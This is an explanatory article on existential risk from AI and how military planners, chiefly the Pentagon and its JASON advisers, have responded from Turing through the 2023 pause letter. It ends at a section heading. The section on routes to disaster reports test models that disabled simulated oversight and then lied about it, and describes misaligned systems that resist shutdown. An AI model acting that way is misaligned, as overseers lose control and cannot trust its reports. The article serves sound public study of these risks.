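# Existential Risk from Artificial Intelligence: What Leading Scientists Say and How Seriously Military Planners Take It

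## What the scientists warn of and what military planning consists of

Existential risk from artificial intelligence (AI) is the possibility that advanced AI systems could kill everyone or permanently end humanity's control over its own future. The idea is nearly as old as the computer, and Alan Turing, Norbert Wiener and I. J. Good, all founders of the field, raised versions of it. It reached a wide public in 2023, when hundreds of researchers and executives signed a one-sentence statement that placed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Meanwhile, the armed forces of the major powers have been bringing AI into intelligence analysis, cyber operations and weapons. Military planners prepare for disasters that may never happen, so their documents and budgets are a second source of evidence about how serious the danger is. Scientists and military planners often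 use the same terms for different things, so comparing their views requires some care.

### Existential risk, extinction, catastrophe, loss of control

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *Existential Risk*, defines an existential risk as one that threatens the premature extinction of intelligent life from Earth or the permanent and drastic destruction of its potential. It would therefore also be an existential catastrophe if people survived indefinitely under machines they could never again overrule. The philosopher Hilary Greaves points out in *Concepts of existential catastrophe* that humanity will die out eventually, if only because the universe will run down, so the catastrophe would be dying out prematurely.

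American law defines the term more narrowly. Title 6 of the U.S. Code, on domestic security, limits "existential risk" to outcomes that would result in human extinction, and uses "global catastrophic risk" for events severe enough to significantly harm or set back civilization worldwide. An official who follows the statute and a scientist who follows Bostrom can therefore give different probabilities for "existential risk" while expecting the same future.

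Catastrophe here means mass death short of extinction, but surveys define it differently. One sets the threshold at more than 10 million deaths. An expert study led by the Massachusetts Institute of Technology also counted major global economic disruption and comparable harm to society, according to TechTarget's *MIT study warns of major AI risk*. A worldwide depression might meet the second definition with far fewer than 10 million deaths.

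Loss of control is the least settled of the four. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), which has an advisory panel of experts from over 30 countries and international bodies, defines it as AI systems operating outside anyone's control, where regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. *Signals in the Noise* (2026) compares this with a looser definition from the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, under which control is lost when a system has strayed so far from its authorised limits that its operator can neither prevent unintended outcomes nor restore an earlier safe state. It notes that even a chatbot slipping past a safety rule technically counts.

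Researchers also disagree about whether loss of control requires the AI to do anything. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) includes both "active" loss of control, in which AI systems undermine the measures meant to restrain them, and "passive" loss, in which people hand control over. Bengio and colleagues' chapter on the subject and *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) cover only the active kind. A percentage for "loss of control" therefore means little unless the reader knows which kind the question covered.

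*AI and the Future of National Security*, a 2026 survey of American national security practitioners by Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, found a median estimate of 33% for the chance of AI operating outside human control within ten years. Most respondents put the chance of AI causing human extinction within fifty years below 1%. An official could consistently give both answers, but only by believing that humanity would survive the half-century in at least about 97 of every 100 cases where it lost control. This is because the chance of extinction must be at least the chance of losing control multiplied by the chance that extinction then follows, and 1% divided by 33% is about 3%.

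That belief is understandable. The system might be a fleet of software agents that engineers need months to remove. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) lists five things an AI system would need to function on a global scale: data centres, networks, robots, factories and electric power. Each is a point where people could contain it. A scientist at RAND, a research organisation with long ties to the American military, argued in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* that an AI could not easily cause human extinction. But the official's 1% covers only extinction. Gruetzemacher notes that an irreversible loss of control might leave people alive but wholly marginalised, which Bostrom would count as existential.

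Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI about as capable as people across nearly all intellectual work, and superintelligence is AI far more capable than people across the same range. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) announced that President Trump had signed an order on 29 September 2026 replacing the term "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence". *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'* (Compton, 2026) reports that federal agencies are to use the new term and its abbreviation, SI, in official communications. A Pentagon paper on "Super Intelligence" may therefore be about ordinary AI, such as software for sorting invoices.

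### Four routes to disaster

In deliberate misuse, people who want to do great harm but lack the skill get help from AI. The usual example is building a biological weapon. General-purpose AI systems can already supply details about pathogens and expert-level laboratory instructions, and in 2025 several companies added safeguards to new models because their tests could not rule out meaningful help to novices. Bengio and colleagues consider it hard to judge how much the need for materials still holds novices back. The AI may do exactly what its user asks, so the danger lies in the user, which makes this route the easiest of the four for a security service to recognise.

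The second route is the loss of control of a misaligned system, one that pursues goals its makers or users did not intend. Misalignment can arise without malice. In one experiment, researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. A far more capable system with a wrong goal might conceal what it was doing or resist being switched off, since being stopped would keep it from reaching its goal. According to Bengio and colleagues, disaster requires that a system be able to undermine control, tend to use that ability, and be in a position to do so. Some of this behavior has appeared in laboratory tests, where models told to achieve a goal "at all costs" disabled simulated oversight and then made false statements about what they had done.

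Bengio and colleagues judged that the systems of the time could not yet cause a loss of control in their strict sense, but their evidence predates December 2025. By September 2026, Mariami Tkeshelashvili had referred to recent "cybersecurity incidents involving loss of control of frontier models" (the most capable models in existence) in the Institute for Security and Technology's *Safety Takes a Back Seat*. Those incidents do not establish that control would be impossible to regain, but they make it harder to treat the whole route as hypothetical.

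AI risk overlaps with older military fears where AI could make war more likely or more destructive. The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group, describes three mechanisms in an overview of AI misuse. First, AI could speed up weapons development and make the stakes look all-or-nothing, giving a government that expects to fall behind more reason to fight early. Second, it could produce weapons more destructive than nuclear ones. Third, automated systems could miscalculate, or weaken nuclear deterrence, the threat of retaliation that discourages a first strike. For instance, a country that fears its enemy will use AI to find its hidden missiles has a motive to launch them before it loses them. None of these mechanisms requires misaligned AI, and the immediate deaths might all come from weapons that exist today.

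People could gradually surrender decisions to AI without anyone intending harm, and perhaps without an identifiable moment of failure. Organisations delegate to AI because their competitors do and because the systems usually perform well. People stop checking the results, then lose the skills they would need to check them. Gruetzemacher describes an end state in which societies have depended on AI for so long that they have lost control of infrastructure or can no longer agree to switch the systems off. Each step can be sensible for whoever takes it. A commander who waits for human analysis may lose to one who does not, and both may end up in a war too fast for either to supervise. There is early evidence for the psychological part of this process, automation bias, which is the habit of trusting a machine's output without enough scrutiny, but the claim that the process would end in permanent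 disempowerment is based on argument rather than evidence.

Which routes people find plausible depends on what they expect AI to become. The Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* (2026) sorts opinion into three camps, which see AI as an overhyped "mirage", a powerful but "normal technology", or a possible path to "autonomous power". People in the second camp can worry a good deal about misuse, war and excessive trust in machines, but fear of a misaligned system that nobody can stop belongs mainly to the third. A planner may therefore take several of the scientists' warnings seriously while rejecting the one that gets the most attention. Others accept the danger in principle but give it low priority. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real—and what should we do about them?* (2025) urged policymakers to spend most of their time on more urgent harms, partly because it held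 that AI progress had slowed, a claim that has not held up.

### Who counts as a leading scientist

Without a test of who counts as a leading scientist, each side of the argument could choose its own authorities. Three tests are common. The first is winning a major prize, above all the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, or a Nobel. The second is how often other researchers cite a person's work. The third and broadest is publishing at the main machine-learning conferences, such as NeurIPS and ICML, which have thousands of authors.

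All three measure standing in research rather than skill at forecasting. Yoshua Bengio, who chairs the *International AI Safety Report*, won the Turing Award for work on the neural networks behind today's AI. His senior advisers include Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate for related work, and Daron Acemoglu, a Nobel laureate in economics. Another adviser, Arvind Narayanan, is a prominent sceptic about runaway AI, so being on the list does not imply alarm. *Managing AI Risks in an Era of Rapid Progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2023) warned of malicious use and an irreversible loss of human control. Its co-authors included the AI researcher Stuart Russell and the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, a Nobel laureate in economics. Kahneman's distinction in a neighbouring field suggests that the argument is serious, but it is weak evidence of what neural networks will do.

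Company staff form a separate group, even when they have the same prizes and publications. They see unreleased systems and know things outsiders do not, but they also have salaries and often shares that depend on the technology. That interest can lead them to play down danger, because talking about it may invite regulation, or to emphasize it, because doing so may advertise the product's power. The *International AI Safety Report* notes that developers have incentives to keep important information to themselves, and it lists Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI as reviewers, separately from its independent writers. Researchers move between universities and companies, so the two groups are not fully distinct.

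### What military planners produce

Military planning can be traced through documents and decisions. National strategies state a government's goals and the dangers it ranks highest. Threat assessments, usually written by intelligence agencies, cover who or what could do harm. Directives set out what the forces must or may not do, and budgets limit what they can spend. In exercises, staffs and units practise a response, either around a table or in the field. Contingency plans prepare for an event that may never happen, down to which units would move and on whose order. A strategy may be largely rhetoric, but a contingency plan takes up staff time and a budget line takes money from something else.

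Much of this work starts with an opponent. The Federation of American Scientists uses a common national security formula, risk = threat × vulnerability × consequence, where threat covers the actors, intentions and capabilities that could lead to harm. Because the terms are multiplied, an analyst who looks only for hostile actors and finds none will rate the risk from AI as zero, however terrible the consequence. The Federation notes that the line between threat and vulnerability may blur with very powerful systems, because weak oversight of one's own AI could turn that AI into the threat. A planning staff organised around foreign adversaries has no obvious team to handle such a threat.

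### Six questions to put to planners

How seriously military planners take a danger is easier to judge from what they do about it than from how they describe it. They have faced the danger of accidental nuclear war for decades, and how they handle it gives an idea of what a full response looks like.

1. Do they name it? In 1971 the United States and the Soviet Union signed an agreement that dealt expressly with accidental and unauthorised nuclear launches.
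2. Do they assess it? American warning computers falsely reported Soviet missile attacks in 1979 and 1980, and two senators investigated the causes for the Senate Armed Services Committee.
3. Do they make someone responsible? In 2018 the US defence secretary put the head of Strategic Command in charge of nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), the systems that warn of attack and carry launch orders.
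4. Do they pay for work on it? From the 1960s the United States fitted many of its nuclear weapons with coded locks, so that whoever held a weapon could not arm it alone.
5. Do they rehearse it? Missile crews drill the procedures for checking that a launch order is genuine. Operators of the Washington–Moscow hotline, which opened in 1963, have sent each other regular test messages.
6. Do they limit their own conduct because of it? In 1968 the United States stopped keeping nuclear-armed bombers constantly in the air, after crashes in Spain and Greenland spread radioactive material.

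The last question is the hardest test to pass, because limiting one's own forces might give an enemy an advantage. The United States passed it only in part. It grounded the bombers but kept land-based missiles ready to launch within minutes, because it judged that slower missiles would carry a danger of their own. Planners can take a risk seriously on all six counts and still choose to accept much of it.

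An American law shows how a government can answer some of the questions without its armed forces doing much. An opinion article in Breaking Defense (2022) criticised the United States for never having made a coordinated, government-wide assessment of global catastrophic risks or a plan for them. In December 2022 Congress ordered an assessment, to be repeated every ten years. The law names nuclear war and includes threats from "emerging technologies" without singling out AI. RAND's resulting study, by Willis, Narayanan and colleagues (2024), covered AI alongside nuclear war, pandemics, climate change, asteroids and supervolcanoes. This counts as naming and assessing the risk, but Congress gave the lead to the Secretary of Homeland Security and put the defence secretary and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's most senior officer, on a long list of people to consult.

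### What secrecy hides

Governments classify most contingency plans, many threat assessments and some budgets. Much of what historians know about the American nuclear war plan of the early 1960s comes from papers the government released decades later. If a military staff somewhere has written a plan for an AI system that escapes control, the public probably does not know about it.

Public silence is therefore weak evidence that militaries are not preparing, though how weak depends on what is missing. Suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance that a secret plan exists, and that such a plan would stay hidden 95% of the time. Finding nothing should lower their estimate only to about 49%. A large spending programme is harder to hide. If it would stay hidden only 20% of the time, finding nothing should lower the same 50% estimate to about 17%. These percentages are invented, but they show why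 finding nothing in published budgets and directives is stronger evidence than finding no contingency plans, which outsiders could not expect to see.

Published statements are also imperfect evidence, because governments write them partly for allies, rivals and voters. The United States holds open hearings and publishes long budget documents, while China and Russia disclose far less. A simple count of public references would therefore make American planners look more concerned than their counterparts, whether or not they are.

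## Early warnings and the first answers from defence advisers, 1951 to 2021

Scientists published warnings about intelligent machines for more than sixty years before the Pentagon's scientific advisers published a considered reply in January 2017. A few mathematicians worked out the main arguments between 1951 and 1965, but most of their colleagues ignored or doubted these arguments for the next half-century. When American defence officials wrote their first rules for autonomous weapons in 2012, they were concerned with the narrower problem of weapons attacking unintended targets.

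### Turing, Wiener and Good

Turing (1951), in *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, proposed building a simple machine that learned from experience and having a schoolmaster train it with two keys, one for pleasure and one for pain. He thought such machines would not take long to "outstrip our feeble powers". They would never die and could sharpen their wits by talking to one another, so he expected them to take control at some stage. He gave this idea a single paragraph at the end of the talk and did not say what the machines would do with their power. In another talk that year, quoted in Wilks (2019), *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?*, he thought humanity would feel greatly humbled even if people kept control by cutting the electricity "at strategic moments". According to *Mocking AI Panic*, he called the prospect "remote" but "not astronomically remote", and expected it within a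 thousand years if it came at all.

Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control in animals and machines), explained how things could go wrong with a machine that had no ambition to rule. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) attacked the common belief that a machine can produce only what its makers put in. Programs that learned to play checkers could already beat their programmers after 10 to 20 hours of training. People could probably work out eventually why such a machine had made a move, but the game might be over by then. An off switch would not help an operator who learned too late that he should have used it. Wiener compared the operator to a patient with sound muscles who falls because he cannot feel the position of his limbs.

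He concluded from this that before starting a machine that acts too fast for anyone to interrupt, people should make certain that its goal is what they really want, and not just "a colorful imitation of it". For example, a bottle factory set to maximise output could bankrupt its owner with unsaleable bottles before he noticed.

Wiener's gravest example was military. He thought it quite possible that learning machines would one day control the button in a "push-button war". Nobody could train them on real nuclear wars, because enough wars to learn from would probably have wiped out humanity already, so the training would have to come from war games. If the rules for winning the game differed from what the country wanted, the machine might win on points even if the country did not survive. Wiener published this description of a misaligned system inside a nuclear command in *Science*, one of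 the most widely read scientific journals, at the height of the Cold War.

I. J. Good, a statistician who had broken German codes with Turing, was far more cheerful, although he had said in a 1959 lecture that machines that design better machines might lead to either a utopia or the extermination of the human race. In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, Good (1962) guessed that the breakthrough would come in 1978. He wanted there eventually to be only one such machine, controlled by the United Nations, because several might come into conflict. He also suggested, perhaps not quite seriously, that if America and Russia each built one, the two machines would presumably decide to merge.

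His best-known argument appeared three years later and goes as follows.

1. Call a machine "ultraintelligent" if it far surpasses every intellectual activity of any person, however clever.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design better machines than people can, including machines better than itself.
4. Those machines could design better ones still, and so on, in what Good called an "intelligence explosion".
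5. Human intelligence would fall far behind, and the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make.

Good attached a condition to the last step: the machine must be "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Writers after Good often drop this condition, though Connolly, Althaus and Skipper quote it in full in *Good Machine, Nice Machine, Superintelligent*. It adds a warning to what is otherwise a promise, but Good himself wanted to press ahead. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) opens with the claim that human survival depends on building the machine early.

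flyingpenguin's *Good 1964* reproduces Good's thanks to a typist at "IDA", almost certainly the Institute for Defense Analyses, which does research for the Pentagon. If so, someone at a defence institute typed a copy of his intelligence explosion argument about fifty years before the Pentagon asked anyone to assess it.

### Where the argument can fail

In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) restated Good's reasoning so that opponents could see exactly which premises they had to deny. He used "AI" for machines with human-level intelligence, "AI+" for machines more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and "AI++" for machines as far beyond that person as the person is beyond a mouse. His three premises are that there will be AI before long, that AI will soon lead to AI+, and that AI+ will soon lead to AI++. "Before long" means within centuries, and "soon" means within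 decades. Each premise makes an exception for "defeaters", such as a disaster, a lack of interest or a deliberate decision to stop.

The argument also assumes that intelligence can be measured and compared. A critic can deny that, or accept it but deny that each improvement enables the next at the same rate. In a hypothetical case where every generation of machines is 10% better than the last, the fiftieth is more than a hundred times better than the starting point. If the gains instead halve each time, from 10% to 5% to 2.5% and so on, the total improvement levels off at about 21%.

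Machines that made themselves faster could shorten the timetable. Suppose they double their speed after two years of work, and each further doubling takes the same amount of work. The second doubling then takes one year, the third six months and the fourth three months, and 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … adds up to four years. Chalmers accepted that physical limits would keep their speed from becoming infinite, but saw little reason to think that the process would stop anywhere near the human level.

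Good's argument does not show that the resulting machines would do harm. Showing that requires something like Wiener's point about purposes. The modern case for existential risk combines Wiener's reason why the first purpose people give a machine might be wrong with Good's reason why they might not get a second try.

Sceptics could easily criticise the early forecasts because their dates proved wrong. Good first gave 1978 and later the end of the twentieth century, and both passed without his prediction coming true. Chalmers himself wrote that he would be surprised to see human-level AI within three decades, but he thought the chance of it before 2100 was somewhat over one half. He also noted that academics had largely left the subject to internet forums and popular books.

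### A sceptical panel, two open letters and two surveys

The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the field's main scientific society, examined the matter in 2008 and 2009. Its president, Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, convened a panel of leading researchers, who met at Asilomar in California. In their interim report, they were sceptical overall about an intelligence explosion and large-scale loss of control, but saw value in research on understanding and verifying the behaviour of complex systems to reduce surprises. The Pentagon's advisers reached much the same two conclusions eight years later.

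In 2012 and 2013 Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom surveyed a wider group and published the results as *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*. They approached people at conferences on the philosophy of AI and on AGI, members of the Greek AI association, and the 100 most cited authors in the field. Of 549 people, 170 replied. The median respondent gave a 50% chance that by 2040 machines would be able to do most human professions at least as well as a typical person, and a 90% chance by 2075. On average, respondents gave an 18% chance that the long-run effect on humanity would be "extremely bad (existential catastrophe)". The figure was 24% among those at the AGI conferences and 8% among the most cited authors, of whom only 29 answered. People who attend a conference on AGI probably find AGI more plausible than most researchers do, so the overall average depends partly on whom Müller and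 Bostrom asked.

The warnings reached newspapers in 2014. In an article quoted in *Mocking AI Panic*, the physicists Stephen Hawking, Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek and the AI researcher Stuart Russell wrote that "Success in creating AI would be the biggest event in human history", and that it might also be the last. They argued that the effect of AI depends in the short term on who controls it, and in the long term on whether anyone can control it at all. They chiefly complained that hardly anyone was doing serious research on the problem. Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, published the same year, made the case at greater length.

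The non-profit Future of Life Institute organised a milder open letter in January 2015. Its signatories, who included many AI researchers as well as Hawking and Elon Musk, called for research to make AI systems robust and beneficial, so that they do what people want. The letter did not predict extinction, but much of the press coverage confused it with remarks its famous signatories had made elsewhere, such as Hawking's warning to the BBC that full AI could end the human race.

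In a second letter, in July 2015, thousands of AI and robotics researchers asked governments to ban offensive autonomous weapons that lack meaningful human control. They feared an arms race that would make such weapons as cheap and common as Kalashnikov rifles, so that buyers could use them for assassinations or ethnic killing. The danger they described came from people misusing weapons that work as intended.

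Katja Grace and colleagues ran a better survey in 2016 for *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* They contacted all 1,634 authors at the 2015 NIPS (now NeurIPS) and ICML conferences, and 352 replied. They asked some respondents when unaided machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and the combined forecast gave this a 50% chance within 45 years. They asked others when machines would be able to take over every occupation, which sounds like nearly the same question, and the answer was 122 years. Because these answers differ so much, neither date deserves much confidence.

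The same researchers gave a median probability of 5% to an "extremely bad (e.g., human extinction)" outcome if such machines arrived. Extinction was only an example in the question, so the 5% also covers other extremely bad outcomes. The respondents were machine-learning researchers with no special interest in AGI, but 70% thought Russell's argument about machines with the wrong goals described at least a moderately important problem. Few thought it more valuable to work on than the field's other problems.

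### What the Pentagon required of autonomous weapons

By the time of the letters, the Department of Defense already had a policy on autonomy, *DoDD 3000.09* (2012). It covers autonomous weapons, which, once switched on, can select and attack targets without further action by an operator, and semi-autonomous weapons, which attack only targets that a person has chosen. Commanders and operators must be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Paul Scharre led the working group that drafted the policy, and his *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy* (2023) describes its later revision as the first major update since 2012.

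The stated purpose of the current version, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), is to reduce failures that could lead to "unintended engagements". Such failures had occurred during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, when American Patriot missile batteries, which could identify and engage aircraft with very little human input, shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy fighter and killed three airmen.

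The safeguards are those of careful engineering. Designers must test a weapon under realistic conditions, against an adversary who adapts. The weapon must finish its attack within the time and area its commander intended, or stop or ask for instructions. Operators need clear controls for switching functions on and off. Three senior officials must approve most new autonomous weapons before formal development, and three must also approve them before deployment. The exceptions include supervised systems that defend a base or ship against a sudden mass of incoming missiles, where waiting for a human decision on each one could be fatal.

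The directive neither bans autonomous weapons nor requires a human in the loop for each attack. Human Rights Watch (2023) criticised the revision for keeping the ambiguities of the 2012 version, and the Arms Control Association pointed out that neither version defines "appropriate levels of human judgment". A Department of Defense official called the revision "a clarification, not a major change". The main additions came from ethical principles the department adopted in 2020, including one that its AI must be "governable", meaning that people must be able to disengage or deactivate a system that behaves in unintended ways.

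That principle would fit the scientists' worries well, but both versions of the directive exclude autonomous cyber capabilities, and the current one excludes any system that is not a weapon. An AI agent that spread through computer networks against its operators' wishes would fall outside the directive. The officials behind it feared a weapon that fires at the wrong target, and they included many sensible procedures to prevent that.

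### The JASON study

JASON is a group of independent scientists, mostly university professors, who have advised the US government since 1960. In 2016 the Pentagon's research and engineering office asked it to study AGI. JASON's report, *Perspectives on Research in Artificial Intelligence and Artificial General Intelligence* (2017), includes the office's request as an appendix. The office hoped to obtain AGI for use in robots. It said that existing robots worked in orderly, predictable settings but failed in the disorder of a battlefield, so the Pentagon would need "the science base for general machine intelligence" to build versatile ones.

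JASON was commissioned to answer four questions. One was whether anyone had made the breakthroughs needed for a machine to acquire knowledge in a general way, and JASON answered, "Generally speaking, no." Another was whether there had been enough progress to create elements of general reasoning and planning. Deep learning worked in some open settings, such as self-driving cars in cities, but in the group's view this had not come from general intelligence. A third question, about neuroscience, was whether researchers understood people well enough to build machines that users would trust, and JASON again answered no.

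The last question came directly from the scientists' campaign. It cited the January 2015 letter, published about eighteen months earlier, and asked whether the Pentagon could trust AI agents to perform correctly and whether anyone could verify that they would do "what we want them to do". The Pentagon had thus taken up the letter as a question about quality control. JASON replied that methods for verifying AI were "at present, immature", and recommended that the Pentagon help to turn AI into a true engineering discipline.

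The study's members held three days of unclassified briefings in June and July 2016. The seventeen briefers included Peter Norvig of Google, AAAI president Tom Dietterich, and Stuart Russell, who spoke on the prospects for general intelligence. The group looked only at basic research and received no briefings on military development programmes.

On existential risk it was blunt. To most computer scientists, JASON wrote, the claimed threats "seem at best uninformed". Its reasoning had several parts.

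The group described AGI as a small research area whose fame exceeded its achievements, and said the rapid advances were happening elsewhere. Success at particular tasks did not show that machines were becoming generally intelligent. In 1997 a newspaper article had suggested that a computer able to beat a human champion at Go would be approaching real intelligence. AlphaGo did so in 2016 using neural networks, massive search and practice, without a breakthrough in general thinking. The group also separated two meanings of "autonomy". A robot sentry or a drone that lands itself responds to its sensors by following rules, which may be complicated, while an autonomous agent in the philosophical sense sets its own goals. Military systems had the first kind of autonomy and were "not even a small step" towards the second. The group quoted the AI100 study of 2016, in which a panel of prominent AI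 researchers had found no sign of an imminent threat to humankind and no machines with long-term goals of their own.

JASON's argument is a reasonable answer to the fear of a robot that becomes conscious and wants to rule, but it doesn't address Wiener's concern well. He worried that a machine would pursue the goal people gave it too fast for them to notice that they gave it the wrong one. JASON's claim about most computer scientists was also weaker than it sounded, because it cited no poll. The machine-learning researchers in a survey that Grace and colleagues published a few months later did not appear to consider the whole subject uninformed.

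The study's own technical chapters contain some of the best evidence for the worriers' case. JASON listed qualities it called the "ilities", such as reliability, maintainability, accountability and verifiability, and judged deep learning weak on all of them. The weakness might be inherent, because a neural network has millions or billions of numerical settings, which training adjusts automatically, and nobody can tell from them what the network will do with every possible input. In one experiment, a network correctly identified a photograph of a panda with 57.7% confidence. Researchers then calculated which tiny change to the pixels would push the network most directly towards a different answer, and added it to the photograph. The panda looked the same to a human, but the network now called it a gibbon, with 99.3% confidence. JASON thought mistakes like this were probably intolerable in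 military systems, and called unreliability a potential roadblock to using AI in lethal ones.

In 2017 the Pentagon's advisers held that people could not fully predict or verify how neural networks would behave, and that the armed forces would increasingly depend on these networks. They did not reach the scientists' conclusion because they thought such systems would stay narrow. They advised the Pentagon to keep its AGI research "modest" and to put more into AI that helps people do their jobs.

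### What later progress overtook

That view now looks mistaken. JASON saw "no present signs" of a revolution in AGI and expected the breakthroughs in deep learning to affect it "only modestly". Five months later, Google researchers published the transformer, the network design behind today's language models. By 2020, OpenAI's GPT-3 could translate, answer questions and write simple programs without separate training for each task. The general-purpose systems of 2026 are also built on deep learning.

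JASON came close to predicting how this would happen. Its study described training a network to predict the next word of a sentence, and presented this as useful for translation and for answering questions about the text. Next-word prediction, on a vastly larger scale, became the basis of general-purpose language models. It also removed much of the dependence on hand-labelled data that the group listed among its main findings, because the next word in ordinary text serves as the label. The group also showed a street scene and remarked that no machine could discuss whether one person in it would put money in another's tip bag. It added that a large enough collection of human activities might one day make this possible, and current models routinely answer such questions.

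JASON was too optimistic about self-driving cars in its summary, where it wrote that policy now limited them more than technology did. A later chapter contradicts this and is more accurate. There JASON described the cars' performance as only just becoming acceptable in benign conditions, and expected military ground vehicles to need at least a decade of hard work.

Other judgements in the JASON study held up well, and its concern about reliability has lasted the longest. JASON also expected that only large organisations with huge stores of data and computing power would be able to do leading AI research, and that the boundary between AI and AGI would keep moving as machines succeeded at more tasks.

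### The fear of falling behind

Much of the defence world set general AI aside in the years that followed. A slide in a study by MIT Lincoln Laboratory (2019), a defence research centre, gave the study's scope as "Narrow AI not General AI". Some analysts did define general AI, and HCSS's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Defense* (2017), from a Dutch think tank, distinguished it from narrow AI and superintelligence. Ilachinski (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence*, a paper for the defence research organisation CNA, described a lack of consensus between academic researchers and the Pentagon even about what "AI" meant.

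The main worry was now other countries. China announced in 2017 that it intended to lead the world in AI by 2030, and Vladimir Putin said that whoever led in AI would rule the world. In its 2018 AI strategy, published in summary the following February, the Pentagon warned that Chinese and Russian investment threatened to erode America's military advantage. It argued that failing to adopt AI would leave the forces with equipment irrelevant to the country's defence. It also promised research on AI safety, by which it meant systems that are robust, reliable and secure. The department relied on a new Joint Artificial Intelligence Center to carry out the strategy. In December 2018 the centre's director asked RAND for an independent assessment of how ready the Pentagon was for AI, and *The Department of Defense Posture for Artificial Intelligence* (Tarraf, 2020) was the result.

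Congress also created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, chaired by Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google. Robert Work, a former deputy defence secretary, was vice-chair, and Eric Horvitz, who had convened the sceptical AAAI panel, was a member. Several commissioners came from companies that sell AI and computing services to the government, which gave them both expertise and an interest in the government buying more.

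Their final report, in March 2021, opened with the judgement that America was not prepared to defend itself or compete in the AI era. The commissioners feared above all that China would overtake the United States as the leading AI power within ten years. They wanted the armed forces "AI-ready" by 2025. They opposed a worldwide ban on autonomous weapons because they did not trust Russia or China to obey it and saw no good way to check whether they did.

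The commissioners did take seriously one route to catastrophe, in which opposing AI systems could react to each other so fast that a crisis became a war before any leader had decided to fight. They recommended talks with Russia and China on this danger, research on ways to verify future agreements, and a public statement that only humans may authorise the use of nuclear weapons. The danger was similar to Wiener's problem of machines that act faster than their operators can respond. But the commissioners saw it as a reason to build better systems and talk to rivals, and their main recommendations all favoured faster adoption. They did not give comparable attention in their recommendations to the risk of losing control of a superintelligent system.

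### The six questions applied to the period

The Pentagon does quite well on the six questions if the danger is a military AI system that malfunctions. Officials named the problem in 2012, and JASON assessed it in detail. The directive made particular officials responsible for approving weapons. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, paid for work on making AI decisions easier to understand. Realistic testing and operator training are a kind of rehearsal. The forces also accepted a limit on themselves, but a weak one, because senior officials could approve any autonomous weapon they found acceptable.

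Nearly all the answers are no for the permanent loss of human control. JASON raised the danger in order to dismiss it, and spent only a few paragraphs assessing the existential claims. No published document from these years assigned the problem to a military office or gave it a budget, and no exercise on it is publicly known. The one relevant limit, the rule that humans decide whether to use nuclear weapons, also had other justifications.

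Given what people knew in 2017, a small budget for AGI was defensible, because even the researchers who took the danger seriously mostly expected decades of warning. The advice was weaker on when the Pentagon should reconsider. JASON recommended that officials track the fastest-moving areas of AI, but did not suggest which developments would justify another look at the existential risk.

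## The extinction statement and the large surveys, 2022 to 2023

JASON had given the Pentagon no test for deciding when to reconsider general AI. Many scientists reconsidered it after several developments in quick succession. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and millions of people soon found that a single program could write essays, explain jokes and produce working code. GPT-4, a much stronger model, followed on 14 March 2023. By the end of May, human extinction had made front pages because of two public appeals. Most of the percentages that people have quoted since come from two surveys and a forecasting contest conducted in 2022 and 2023.

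### The pause letter

The Future of Life Institute, which had organised the milder open letter of January 2015, dated its new one eight days after GPT-4's release. *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. It asked for a pause that outsiders could verify, and for a government moratorium if the laboratories did not act quickly. Laboratories and independent experts would use the time to write shared safety rules, so that systems following them would be safe "beyond a reasonable doubt". Other AI development could continue.

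The letter's signatories asked whether machines should flood the public with propaganda, automate fulfilling jobs, or eventually outnumber and replace people, and whether humanity should "risk loss of control of our civilization". They also quoted OpenAI's remark that it might "at some point" be important to get independent review before training future systems, and wrote that "that point is now".

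Writing in Fortune on 29 March, Kahn (2023) counted more than 1,100 signatories, including the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and Elon Musk, who founded the AI company xAI that same month. Yoshua Bengio (according to Mila's *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter*) and Stuart Russell also signed. The total eventually reached 31,810, but it is a poor guide to expert opinion because anyone could add a name online and early versions of the list contained forgeries.

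Those who refused to sign had different reasons. Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, who shared the Turing Award with Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, rejected the letter's premise. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, complained that it lacked technical detail about where a pause was needed. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on misaligned AI, thought it asked for far too little. Hinton left Google that spring to speak freely about the dangers, but he did not sign either. He expected Chinese developers to carry on if American ones stopped.

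The Pentagon's chief information officer, John Sherman, told a conference in May 2023 that he opposed a pause for much the same reason, that America's potential adversaries would not observe it. Craig Martell, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, told the same conference that ChatGPT left him "scared to death". He feared that people would believe its fluent falsehoods and that adversaries would use it for disinformation. Both men reacted to the new systems within weeks, but neither was talking about extinction.

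No leading laboratory announced a pause.

### Twenty-two words on extinction

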